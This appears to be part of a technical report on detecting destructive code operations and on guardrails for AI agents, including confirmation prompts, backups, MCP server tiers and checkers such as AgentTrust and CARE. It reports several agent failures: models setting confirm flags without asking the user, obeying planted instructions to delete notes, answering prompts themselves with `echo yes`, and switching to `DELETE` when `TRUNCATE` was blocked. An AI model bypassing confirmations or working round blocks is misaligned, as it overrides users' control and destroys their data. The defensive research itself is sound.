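When a script pipes a dump into `gzip` and then uses `&&` to run a deletion, the `&&` should stop the deletion if the backup fails. But by default the shell uses the exit status of the last command in a pipeline, and `gzip` succeeds even if the dump is empty or incomplete. The deletion then runs with no usable backup. In bash, `set -o pipefail` fixes this, so the scanner has to look for that setting earlier in the script.

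A complete copy may not restore everything. Waghmare and Sufi tested a Git tool with a documented method for undoing a commit. The method restored the files and the branch, but if the commit had completed a merge of two branches, it didn't restore Git's record of the unfinished merge. Under their scheme, whoever declares a backup states which data it saves, how to restore that data and how long the copy will exist. A static scan can compare the data declared as saved with the operation's target, but it can't test the restoration.

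The working version of `cleanup` can also lose log entries. The workers are still running while `copytree` copies their logs, so anything they write in the short time between the copy and the deletion is deleted without being backed up. Stopping the workers first would prevent this.

### Error handling

Good error handling stops the sequence when a step fails. Python does this by default, because an exception that nothing catches ends the function. A handler can therefore make a program more dangerous:

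```python
    except Exception as error:
        print("Backup failed:", error)
```

This is the handler from the working version with its `return` missing. If the backup disk is full, `copytree` raises an error, and the program prints a message and then deletes the only copy of the logs.

A dominance check can also detect a deletion that runs after a failed backup, if the control-flow graph includes error paths. Every step inside `try` that can fail gets an extra arrow to the handler. If the handler then leads to the deletion, the program can reach the deletion without finishing the backup, so the backup's success doesn't dominate the deletion.

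The graph is right only if a failure raises an exception. If the program makes its backup with `subprocess.run(["cp", "-r", log_dir, backup_dir])` and `cp` fails, Python records the error code and continues, so even a correct handler never runs. Adding `check=True` turns the failure into an exception. A scanner needs this information for each function that can make a backup. Similarly, with `ignore_errors=True`, `rmtree` raises no exception when it can't delete part of the directory, so `cleanup` moves on to the sessions without reporting the failure.

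By default, a shell script continues after a command fails. In `cd build; rm -rf *`, for example, `rm` runs even if `cd` fails. A deletion likewise runs after a failed `cp` unless the script uses `set -e`, joins the commands with `&&` or tests for the failure. A backup and deletion on separate lines may therefore be safe in Python, where an uncaught exception stops the script, but unsafe in a shell script.

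Yang and colleagues tested whether detectors catch checks that look right but don't work. They altered 33 repaired functions so that the original attack worked again. In nine, the program logged a failed check and carried on. In the others, the check used the wrong user or too weak a permission. Of the 31 altered functions that every detector judged, FLINT, which uses formal verification, flagged 24. Its underlying language model flagged 14 when asked directly about the same code. Two coding agents using that model, with access to the whole project, flagged 27 and 30. The differences between FLINT and the agents could be due to chance, so these results don't show that formal verification beats a careful reading with more context.

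### Results for each version

| Version of `cleanup` | Word search | Refusal skips the deletion | Copies match their targets and survive | Failed backup stops the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Flagged | No prompt | No copy | No backup |
| The three words only | Passes | No prompt | No copy | No backup |
| Working safeguards | Passes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `print("Cancelled")` instead of `return` | Passes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
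| Copy inside `log_dir` | Passes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Handler without `return` | Passes | Yes | Yes | **No** |

The word search can't distinguish the working version from the four useless or broken ones. Each of the last three differs from the working version by one line that a reviewer could easily overlook.

Passing every test in the table doesn't make the code harmless. The confirmation prompt covers the `pkill` call, but the backups don't. If the caller passes the wrong directory and the user types "yes", the function deletes that directory, although it leaves a copy.

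### Dry runs and path checks

A dry run prints what a program would delete without deleting it. The scanner can test for this the same way it tests for a confirmation prompt, by checking that every path to the deletion passes through the "not a dry run" outcome. The default also matters, because with `dry_run=False`, a caller who doesn't know about the option triggers a real deletion.

Path checks have to dominate the operation and reject bad values, as the first `if` in the working version does. `assert log_dir != "/"` passes the dominance test, but Python skips all `assert` statements when run with `-O`. A scanner should therefore accept an `if` that raises an error and treat an `assert` as weaker evidence.

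### Who has to answer the prompt

A prompt protects nothing if the model can answer it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, studied this problem in tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. An MCP *server* provides tools, such as one that deletes a file. The *host* is the application the user works in, which passes the model's tool calls to the server. Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official list of MCP servers and sorted the destructive tools into five tiers:

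| Tier | What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | 70% |
| T1 | Labels the tool as destructive but never asks | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a flag or token that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can pass on the question, and otherwise goes ahead | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools had no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain. Two language models assigned the labels, and a third settled their disagreements. Two people who labelled 60 of the tools agreed with the models' tier for 58, though they judged a few of the supposedly destructive actions to be reversible or harmless.

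The study also shows that static scanning can miss most destructive tools. Yao and colleagues first used a rule-based extractor to find potentially destructive tools. The extractor checked their names, labels and descriptions, and whether their code called a confirmation step. To test its coverage, the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and found 319 destructive ones. The extractor had not flagged 265 of them (83%). It hadn't recognised about half of these as tools, often because the code registered them through a framework or generated them from a table. The 90% estimate corrects for these misses, but someone who relied on the extractor alone would not have checked most of the destructive tools for safeguards.

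T2 looks like a confirmation step in the source code. The server refuses to delete anything until a call includes `confirm=true`, and the model can read about the flag in the tool's description. Yao and colleagues built a small server like this for deleting notes. When users asked for a deletion, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash included the flag in its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user. In text that the models read, the researchers also planted an instruction to delete a different note. Even when the planted text didn't mention the flag, models supplied it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. These were low-cost models, so the rates may not apply to stronger ones, but any model that can call the tool can set the flag.

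Some servers ask a person for confirmation but can proceed without it. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default ask the user through the host before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 100 of them accept a flag from the model instead, and 30 proceed without any confirmation. A Python script has the same weakness if it catches the error that `input()` raises when no input is available and treats it as a "yes".

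A host can show a confirmation prompt when a server doesn't, but many hosts don't. Of 41 open-source hosts and toolkits for building agents, 32 had no approval step in their default setup. Yao and colleagues estimate that if every host required approval for each tool not labelled as read-only or harmless, the share of combinations with no approval step would fall from 74.9% to 5.4% for the destructive tools their extractor had flagged. Users would also get many more prompts about harmless actions.

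The prompt in the working version of `cleanup` has this problem too. `input()` reads from standard input, so an agent can answer the prompt itself by running `echo yes | python cleanup.py`. The code is the same whether a person or an agent answers, so a scanner should rate the prompt no higher than T2 if an agent is known to run the script.

A confirmation prompt counts only if a person answers it through a channel that the model can't write to. A dialog that the host shows before running the command would qualify, as would an approval page that only the user can open.

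### Why missing checks are hard to match

To find `shutil.rmtree`, a scanner needs one match. To report a missing prompt, it has to establish that no acceptable prompt exists on some path to the operation. If *G* is the set of safeguards the scanner recognises, it flags operation *o* when

there is no *g* in *G* such that *g* controls *o* and covers its target.

Gaps in the list of critical operations and gaps in *G* cause opposite errors. The scanner misses a deletion if the list lacks `os.remove`, but it raises a false alarm on code that does ask for confirmation if *G* lacks the project's own `ask_user()` function. Adding anything that sounds like a prompt to *G* removes the false alarms but makes the scanner accept the useless safeguards again.

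The check may also be far from the operation. In the web applications that Yang and colleagues studied, it could be a comparison in the function itself, a condition inside a database query, an annotation above the function, or code that a developer registered in another file for the framework to run first. Similarly, the function that calls `cleanup` might ask for confirmation, and a scanner that reads one function at a time would then wrongly report a missing prompt.

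General-purpose scanners do poorly on this kind of flaw. Semgrep's access-control rules flagged 17.1% of the flawed functions that Yang and colleagues collected, and 16.2% of the repaired ones. CodeQL flagged none, but its rules for the languages in the test didn't cover this type of flaw. Rahman and colleagues tested static analysers on generated programs that worked but failed a security test, often because a check was missing. The analysers reported a relevant weakness in 15% of these programs and in 12% of the secure ones, so they barely distinguished insecure programs from secure ones.

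Missing confirmation prompts are easier to find when everyone writes them the same way. PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line language, has a standard method called `ShouldProcess` for asking before a change, and function names usually begin with a verb from a fixed list. Microsoft's linter rule *UseShouldProcessForStateChangingFunctions* flags any function whose verb is `Remove`, `Stop`, `Reset` or one of five others unless it declares support for `ShouldProcess`. A companion rule, *ShouldProcess*, flags functions that declare this support but never call the method. As documented, neither rule checks whether the call controls the deletion, and the first misses a function named `Clear-Logs` because `Clear` isn't one of its verbs. Even when a function calls the method, PowerShell by default asks only if the function has declared that its impact is high.

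A scanner can also infer what is normal from the project itself. FLINT flags a function if at least two similar functions in the same application check more than it does. It found a flaw in a plug-in for the chat program Mattermost, where the functions for editing and deleting a comment checked that the user owned it but the function for undeleting one didn't. Similarly, if four clean-up functions in a project ask for confirmation and a fifth doesn't, the fifth is worth reviewing. This method doesn't help with a new project in which none of the functions ask for confirmation.

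Rahman and colleagues use a language model's expectations instead. Their method gives a model a finished program and asks it to reproduce the code, once while reviewing for security and once while reviewing for style. For each token *t* (a word or part of a word), they compare the logarithms ℓ of the probabilities that the model gives to the existing code:

*d*ₜ = ℓ_style(*t*) − ℓ_security(*t*).

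A high value means that the security reviewer would have written something else at that point. If a check is missing, the value rises on the line after the gap, where the reviewer would have inserted it. Ranking statements by their total value put the vulnerable one first in 58% of insecure programs, compared with 9% for a random order. The method ranks statements within a program but doesn't determine whether the program has a flaw. Its instructions are about attackers, so finding missing prompts and backups would need different instructions, which Rahman and colleagues didn't test.

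### Whether a backup changes the class

Researchers disagree about whether a deletion with a good backup should still count as destructive. In the scheme by Waghmare and Sufi, a confirmed backup lowers the deletion's class. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that write their own tools, similarly puts tools with reversible effects in a milder tier. The system sets each tool's tier by the kinds of effect the tool can have. A tool's declaration may rate it as harder to undo than those effects imply, but the system won't start if any tool is rated as easier to undo.

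By contrast, Beno's rules ignore earlier backups. The accompanying instructions also ignore permission, so an operation is still labeled destructive even if the user explicitly allowed it. One advantage of ignoring backups is that a false claim about a backup can't change the label. Ignoring them also suits a classifier that sees one command at a time, because the backup may have been made several commands earlier. The drawback is that code with a tested backup gets the same label as code with none, so the label gives nobody a reason to add a backup.

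Under either position, a static scan can't lower an operation's class because of a backup, since the code hasn't run and the scan can't confirm the backup. The scanner can keep the operation's class and record separately that the code makes a copy, which tests the copy passed, and which operation it covers. A later step that can inspect the finished copy may then lower the class for that operation alone. In the working version of `cleanup`, the copied folder could lower the class of the `rmtree` call, and the `sessions_backup` table could lower the class of the `DELETE`, but the `pkill` call would keep its class.

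## How does the tool decide whether code should be kept, questioned or reverted?

After a scan, the tool has a list of critical operations, whatever it could find out about their targets, and the safeguards that passed their tests. The simplest way to reach a verdict is to look up each operation in a table. This one uses the recovery classes from the first section and counts two safeguards, a confirmation prompt and a backup:

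| If the operation goes wrong, the loss is | No working safeguard | Prompt or backup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable or compensable | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Hard to recover | Ask | Keep | Keep |
| Irreversible | Revert | Ask | Keep |

An operation with an unknown target goes in the bottom row. If a piece of code contains several operations, the strictest verdict applies to all of it. For a command that is about to run, "revert" becomes "block".

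In `cleanup`, `log_dir` could be any path, and nothing shows that another copy of `sessions` exists, so both deletions count as irreversible. The `pkill` call counts as hard to recover. The versions from the previous section then get these verdicts:

| Version of `cleanup` | `rmtree` | `DELETE` | `pkill` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Revert | Revert | Ask | **Revert** |
| The three words only | Revert | Revert | Ask | **Revert** |
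| Working safeguards | Keep | Keep | Keep | **Keep** |
| `print("Cancelled")` instead of `return` | Ask | Ask | Ask | **Ask** |
| Copy inside `log_dir` | Ask | Keep | Keep | **Ask** |
| Handler without `return` | Ask | Ask | Keep | **Ask** |

Three bugs lead to the same verdict, so the tool has to tell the developer which test failed when it asks about the code. The table also gives a confirmation prompt and a backup equal weight, although a backup still helps after someone has typed "yes" by mistake. If an agent runs the script, the prompt shouldn't count as a safeguard, so the verdict on the working version changes from keep to ask.

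*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) uses a stricter table to label test cases for a checker of agents' actions. Low risk means allow, medium means warn, and high or critical means block. An action is at least high risk if undoing it would require something external, such as a backup or a support ticket. Under this table, the original and working versions of `cleanup` are both labelled "block", so adding safeguards doesn't change the label.

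### AgentTrust: the most severe rule decides

AgentTrust sits between an agent and its tools and checks each action just before it happens. It has 170 rules, each of which specifies a text pattern, the types of action it applies to, a risk level and one of four verdicts: allow, warn, review or block. Actions with the verdict "allow" or "warn" go ahead. Those with the verdict "review" go to a person or a second policy for a decision.

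When several rules match, AgentTrust uses the most severe verdict and the highest risk level among them. For example, one rule assigns `sudo` medium risk and a "warn" verdict, and another assigns recursive forced deletion critical risk and a "block" verdict. A command such as `sudo rm -rf /srv/app` matches both, so AgentTrust blocks it.

With this method, a new rule can make a verdict stricter but never more lenient, so adding a rule about something else can't accidentally weaken the deletion rule. However, exceptions have to go inside the blocking rule. For example, Yang's test cases expect the checker to allow `rm -rf ./node_modules` and block `rm -rf /`, but a separate rule allowing `node_modules` would have no effect if the deletion rule also matched.

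By default, AgentTrust allows any action that matches no rule or risk pattern, so it can allow a deletion command that none of them covers. An error inside AgentTrust, by contrast, leads to a review. A stricter team can change the default for unmatched actions to "review".

AgentTrust can also consult a language model, but only when the rules give a warning or call for a review. It keeps the more severe of the two answers, so the model can stop an action that the rules would have let through with a warning, but it can't clear a false alarm. Yang also tested a version that sends the model the actions the rules allowed as well, which caught more of the dangerous actions but raised more false alarms.

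### CARE: adding up the evidence

CARE, the shell-command checker by Liu and colleagues, combines four kinds of evidence about a command *c* into one score:

score(*c*) = *w*ₛₑₘ·*s*ₛₑₘ(*c*) + *w*ₚₐₜₕ·*s*ₚₐₜₕ(*c*) + *w*ₚₐₜ·*s*ₚₐₜ(*c*) + *w*ₛₜᵣ·*δ*ₛₜᵣ(*c*)

Each *w* is a weight, and the four weights add up to 1. By default, *w*ₛₑₘ, *w*ₚₐₜₕ and *w*ₚₐₜ are 0.30 each and *w*ₛₜᵣ is 0.10. The other symbols are scores between 0 and 1:

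| Symbol | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| *s*ₛₑₘ | What kind of command it is | 0 for reading a file, 0.15 for copying or moving, 0.40 for network transfers, 1.00 for destructive commands; risky options add to the score |
| *s*ₚₐₜₕ | The most sensitive path it touches | 0 in the project's workspace, 0.70 for writing to `/etc`, 1.00 for a destructive command aimed at `/` |
| *s*ₚₐₜ | The strongest match among 139 known risky patterns | The rule's confidence, multiplied by 1.00 if it comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, or by 0.60 if it has no public source |
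| *δ*ₛₜᵣ | Suspicious structure | 0.05 for an ordinary pipe, 0.90 for `eval`, 1.00 for piping text into a shell |

Take the disguised deletion mentioned earlier, which stores the parts of `rm -rf /var/log/*` in variables and joins them with `eval`. In the worked example by Liu and colleagues, its four scores are 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90, so

score = 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 1.00 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.975.

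CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more, so it denies this one. (The paper's own list of sensitive paths gives only 0.70 for writing to `/var/log`. That would lower the total to 0.885, with the same verdict.)

No single kind of evidence can reach 0.35, because the largest weight is 0.30. A command that CARE classes as destructive scores 0.30 if it touches no sensitive path and matches no pattern, which puts it in the middle band. CARE therefore has a second set of rules for that band. It denies a command if it matches a pattern from a public catalogue with high confidence, if it belongs to a high-risk class and has a high *s*ₛₑₘ, or if it writes to a protected path or touches secrets such as private keys. The remaining commands go to a language model. In the main test, 117 of 549 commands fell in the middle band. The rules denied 94 of them, and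 the other 23 went to the model.

Two other worked examples show why commands in the middle band need further review. A harmless `rsync` command that copies a build folder to another server scores 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.345. A command that makes a hidden script start whenever the shell exits scores only 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. No single threshold could allow the first and deny the second, but the language model judged both correctly.

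Unlike AgentTrust's model, CARE's model can overrule a warning and allow a command. CARE never refers a command to a person. A team can also run CARE without the model, and it then denies every command in the middle band.

The score can miss danger in unfamiliar commands. A program that isn't on CARE's list gets an *s*ₛₑₘ of 0.35, which adds 0.105 to the total, and CARE allows the command if nothing else about it looks suspicious. The web request that deleted PocketOS's database used `curl`, which counts as a network transfer and adds 0.12. CARE would have allowed that request too, unless one of the patterns or a context adjustment had raised the score.

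Liu and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds by testing them on a separate set of commands. A stricter setting lowers the thresholds to 0.10 and 0.20, and a looser one raises them to 0.20 and 0.50. They tell the language model that misses are "far costlier" than false alarms, but don't say by how much. A team that can roughly estimate the harm from each kind of error can work out where to set the threshold.

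### The cost threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a piece of code will do harm if the tool keeps it. Let *L* be the loss in that case, and let *C* be the cost of reverting code that was harmless, such as the time a developer needs to notice and write it again. Assume that reverting harmful code costs nothing. The expected costs are then

keep: *pL*    revert: (1 − *p*)*C*.

Reverting is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*L* + *C*) > *C*, so the tool should revert when

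*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

Suppose a harmful deletion wastes 1,000 minutes of work and a needless revert wastes 10. The tool should then revert code when *p*, the probability that the code is harmful, exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. If *p* is 2%, keeping the code wastes 20 minutes on average and reverting it wastes 9.8, so the tool should revert it even though it is 98% likely to be harmless.

For a build folder that takes 20 minutes to recreate, the threshold is 10/30, or 33%. The rows of the first table follow this reasoning, since a larger possible loss justifies a stricter verdict on the same evidence.

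A prompt and a backup affect different terms in the formula. A prompt lowers *p*, because somebody may stop the deletion. A backup lowers *L*, but only if it works. If restoring from it takes 50 minutes, the threshold rises from 1% to 10/60, or about 17%.

Neither AgentTrust nor CARE produces a value for *p*. Liu and colleagues state that their score is not a probability, so a score of 0.18 doesn't mean an 18% chance of harm. AgentTrust reports a "confidence", but this is a fixed number for each combination of evidence types found. An action that raised no suspicion gets 0.60. To estimate *p*, a team would have to record past cases and count how many at each score were harmful. With a threshold near 1%, this takes thousands of cases, because a few hundred would include only a handful of harmful ones.

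### Asking a person

Asking has a cost too. Let *A* be the cost of interrupting someone, and let *h* be the share of harmful code that this person catches. Assume, generously, that they never reject harmless code. The expected cost of asking is then

*A* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L*.

With a perfect reviewer, *h* is 1 and the expected loss from asking is just *A*. If an interruption takes one minute and the other numbers stay the same, asking has the lowest expected loss whenever *p* is between 0.1% and 90%, so the tool should ask about nearly everything it is unsure of.

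Human reviewers get tired and can stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code and attributes this partly to such *approval fatigue*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99% of them. Measuring *h* requires showing people commands that are known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

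Asking is the cheapest option when

*A* / (*hL*) < *p* < (*C* − *A*) / ((1 − *h*)*L* + *C*).

With *L* = 1,000, *C* = 10 and *A* = 1, this gives:

| Reviewer | Harmful code caught (*h*) | Asking is cheapest when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.1% and 90% |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 0.59% and 1.07% |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | 0.74% and 1.03% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | Never |

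Asking the average tester is worthwhile only in a very narrow range. Once a tester has answered 50 prompts, keeping or reverting the code is always better than asking, so a tool that asks about every `rmtree` can make its later questions useless.

Reviewers may catch more dangerous commands in real projects than these rates suggest. The testers were not risking their own files, and the figures come from a company that was arguing for replacing the prompts with its own classifier. If a reviewer caught half of the dangerous commands, asking would be worthwhile between 0.2% and 1.8%. That range is wider than at the reported rates but still much narrower than for a perfect reviewer.

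People also avoid the questions. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had turned off the permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Once a user has done that, the real value of *h* for those commands is zero.

People seem to look more closely at larger and less frequent questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are surely about design and not safety. Still, a scanner might do better to ask one question about the whole of `cleanup`, listing its three operations and the test that failed, than to show three separate prompts.

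Another option is to reduce the time lost to each false alarm. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier based on a language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the same study. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. Anthropic says a false alarm then usually leads to a single retry. If that lowers *C* from 10 minutes to one, the threshold for blocking falls from about 1% to about 0.1%, so the tool can be much stricter.

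Retries are risky because an agent may look for a way around the block. In the database experiments by Kaya and colleagues, agents that couldn't use `TRUNCATE` sometimes deleted the rows with `DELETE` instead. In auto mode, the agent has instructions not to work around a block, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Because the person has seen few prompts by then, they may still be paying attention.

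### Reverting code and restoring data

The cost threshold is based on the assumption that reverting harmful code prevents the loss. This is true only if the code hasn't run. Deleting `cleanup` before it runs removes the danger completely.

If a developer merges the original `cleanup`, a scheduled job runs it that night, and the scanner flags it the next morning, `git revert` can remove the function in a new commit. But it won't restore the logs or the rows of `sessions`, or restart the workers. Git doesn't track the database's files, so no earlier commit contains the rows.

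Reverting can cause a new failure. If a migration has dropped the column `phone`, reverting the commit brings back the old program, which uses that column. The database still doesn't have it, so the program fails when it tries to read a phone number.

Auto mode also relies on version control. It lets an agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier because, according to Anthropic, people can review those edits through version control. They can also undo edits to files that Git tracks. But if the agent overwrites a file that was never committed, such as a local settings file, Git has no earlier version to restore.

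For code that has already run, *p* and *L* should describe only what future runs could destroy, because past losses are the same whether the tool keeps the code or reverts it. If a harmful job runs on a schedule, the developer should revert the code before restoring the data, so that the next run doesn't delete it again.

### Compensating actions

A *compensating action* makes up for an earlier action but doesn't necessarily restore the exact state before it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces its use in AI agents to the saga pattern, a database technique from 1987. In a saga, each step of a long job has a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

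For the working version of `cleanup`, they would be:

| Step | Compensating action | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `log_dir` | Copy the folder back from `backup_dir` | Lines written after the copy |
| Delete all sessions | Insert the rows from `sessions_backup` | Nothing, if no row conflicts with a newer one |
| Stop the workers | Start them again | Jobs that were half finished |

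Undoing the steps of `cleanup` in strict reverse order can cause trouble. `cleanup` stops the workers last, so the reversal starts them first, before their log folder exists. If `cleanup` stopped the workers first, the reversal would start them last, after everything they need is back.

The old sessions can also conflict with those of people who signed in after the deletion. SQLite can restart numbering from 1 in an empty table, so it may have given new rows the same numbers as old ones. Inserting the duplicates then fails, and somebody has to decide which session keeps the number.

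POLAR uses compensating actions to reach a verdict before an agent's tool call runs. It searches a handwritten list for actions that would undo the call and gives each one a score *φ* between 0 and 1. An exact inverse gets a score equal to the list writer's confidence in it, *w*. A compensating action that leaves a loss gets *w*(1 − *w*ₗₒₛₛ), where *w*ₗₒₛₛ describes the size of the loss. An irreversible action gets 0. The score for a sequence is that of its weakest step:

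*φ*(sequence) = min *φ*(step).

By default, POLAR refuses a call that scores below 0.80. For example, if the two restored deletions in `cleanup` scored 1 and the restarted workers scored 0.7 because of the lost jobs, the minimum would be 0.7 and POLAR's rule would refuse the function. Using the average, 0.9, would allow it.

Kang and colleagues describe the undo sequence as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will work. The score also doesn't measure whether the user wanted the action. In their tests on simulated customer-service tasks, the refusals improved the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and subject area, and stronger agents often did worse. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, but the result suggests that *C* isn't zero.

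### Checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a system's whole state. Restoring it removes the need to write a separate compensating action for each step. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot of an agent's container before each command and restores that snapshot if the verdict is "block".

A container's checkpoint covers only what is inside the container. If `cleanup` runs in a container and `db` connects to a database on another machine, rolling back restores the log folder but not the sessions. Wu and colleagues turn off the container's network access for this reason, which would keep `cleanup` from reaching the remote database.

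Returning to an earlier state can also erase other people's later work, as in the file tests described in the first section. Even when it doesn't, an undo isn't always exact. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool create a table in SQLite, then undid this by dropping the table. When the table used SQLite's `AUTOINCREMENT` option to number its rows, dropping it left behind an internal table that SQLite had created to keep count. The leftover table is harmless in most programs, but a tool that is supposed to restore the earlier state exactly has to check for it.

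## How often are these scanners right?

Three figures describe how accurate a scanner is. *Recall* is the share of dangerous cases that it flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. A scanner that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so recall means little without one of the other two.

Liu and colleagues tested CARE, their checker for shell commands, on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. They had tuned it on 1,313 others, and they put all commands built from the same template in the same set, so CARE couldn't do well just by having seen near-copies. "Dangerous" covers much more than destructive commands such as `rm -rf /var/log/*`. It also includes commands that give an attacker remote control of the machine, loosen the permissions on a system file, or download a script and immediately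 run it.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17.27% | 0% |
| OpenClaw4Layer, another rule-based checker | 57.27% | 0.30% |
| CARE, static part only | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| CARE with its language model | 75.91% | 0.91% |
| A general coding model asked to judge each command | 67.27% | 11.25% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 58.18% | 7.60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.55% | 1.22% |
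| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 30.00% | 1.82% |
| Granite Guardian | 82.27% | 45.90% |

The regular expressions found 38 of the 220 dangerous commands, and CARE found 167. Granite Guardian found more than either, but it also flagged 151 of the 329 harmless commands. The last three rows show models trained to spot harmful text, which is a different task. The two versions of CARE differ by only three false alarms, all on `rsync` copies to another machine, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

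A short list of patterns did just as badly in the tests of AgentTrust, the checker for agents' actions. Yang reports that 50 regular expressions missed 88.4% of the actions labelled "block", while AgentTrust's 170 rules missed 5.4%. In both studies, the researchers used the pattern list as a baseline for their own checker, so a team that put more work into its patterns might get better results.

### What each layer contributes

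To find out which parts of CARE matter, Liu and colleagues switched off one static layer at a time:

| Layer switched off | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| Type of command | 42.27% | 1.82% |
| Path checks | 52.73% | 1.52% |
| Known risky patterns | 60.91% | 0.30% |

The layer that sorts commands by name and options contributes most, followed by the one that checks the target. The syntax tree adds less than three points. The pattern layer causes five of the six false alarms, but without it CARE would miss 33 more dangerous commands.

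Removing the pattern layer's 16 handwritten rules lowers recall by about seven points, while removing 31 rules taken from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of Unix programs that attackers can misuse, lowers it by less than half a point. The team that wrote the handwritten rules also chose 12 of the dangerous test commands, so those rules may look a little better than they are.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the threshold, the score at which CARE stops allowing a command. Lowering it from 0.15 to 0.10 raises the static version's recall to 96.82%, but the false-positive rate jumps to 23.10%. An unfamiliar program scores at least 0.105 and a network transfer at least 0.12, so the lower threshold stops all of them, even the harmless ones.

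### Results on other test sets

CARE's advantage over plain patterns depends on the commands in the test. Liu and colleagues also used three outside collections of dangerous commands, each paired with an equal number of harmless ones. They report a combined score called F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When the two groups are the same size, recall *r* follows from F1 and the false-positive rate *f*:

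*r* = F1 × (1 + *f*) / (2 − F1).

This gives the recall figures below:

| Dangerous commands | Regular expressions: recall | False-positive rate | Full CARE: recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 from GTFOBins | 35% | 0% | 59% | 13.0% |
| 250 disguised commands | 39% | 0.4% | 89% | 11.6% |
| 123 from Exploit-DB | 70% | 1.6% | 54% | 8.1% |

On Exploit-DB, an archive of published attacks, the 22 regular expressions beat CARE on both measures. Published attacks often repeat stock commands such as `rm -f /tmp/mine` or `dd of=/dev/...`, which simple patterns find easily. The share of dangerous commands the patterns miss therefore varies by test, from 83% in one to 30% in another.

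CARE's false-positive rate is also about ten times higher here than in the main test. The harmless commands came from a pool of 547, of which 170 deliberately contain alarming words. One of those is `find /tmp -name "*.tmp" | xargs rm`, which deletes temporary files. CARE's testers count it as harmless because the user wanted those files deleted, so flagging it is an error in their test. But a scanner meant to list every critical operation should flag it. False-positive rates can't be compared directly between studies that define false positives differently.

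A test also becomes easier once developers have used it to improve their scanner. Yang wrote 630 scenarios after freezing AgentTrust's rules, then added rules for some of the cases the checker had missed and kept those cases in the test. With the added rules, AgentTrust had a miss rate of 6.4%, a false-positive rate of 2.1% and an overall accuracy of 95.4% or 96.7% (the paper gives both). These figures show how well the revised rules handle known cases, and Yang says they don't measure performance on new ones.

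AgentTrust's other test, a set of 300 scenarios, was used to guide the rules from the start. A version with 22 rules gets 44.3% of the verdicts right, and the next version, with 68 rules, gets 94.0%. Four more rules, which match invented web addresses such as `evil.com`, raise the current version from 95.0% to 97.0%. Yang treats 95.0% as the main result because those addresses exist only in the test.

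The choice of scenarios can also hide a component's effect. Switching off the step that unravels disguised commands changes nothing on the 300 scenarios, which include few such commands. On the 630 scenarios, it raises the miss rate from 6.4% to 15.7%.

### Adding a language model

CARE's language model can allow a command that the static rules would block, while AgentTrust's can only make a verdict stricter.

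The risk in CARE's approach showed up in a test with 600 commands that a coding model wrote in response to requests for attacks. Liu and colleagues ran the commands in a container and counted those that passed the checker and worked:

| Checker | Harmful commands that got through |
|---|---|
| None | 449 |
| 22 regular expressions | 436 |
| CARE, static part only | 224 |
| Full CARE | 315 |

The language model let through 91 more harmful commands than the static version did, although it had prevented three false alarms in the main test. The same model had written these commands, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this made it too lenient.

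AgentTrust shows the opposite trade-off. When Yang used the model DeepSeek-V3 to check every action that the rules hadn't blocked, the miss rate on the 300 scenarios fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but the false-positive rate rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. The model tended to flag routine commands, such as copying files to a staging server, because it had no information about the project's policies.

Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, as noted in the previous section, so about one in nine got through. The commands tested were clearly dangerous, so the figure may not hold for subtler ones.

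### Rules with written examples

Beno measured how much a rule's wording matters when a model applies it. He works for Agent Approve, which is building this kind of checker into its product, and the study influenced the product's default rules.

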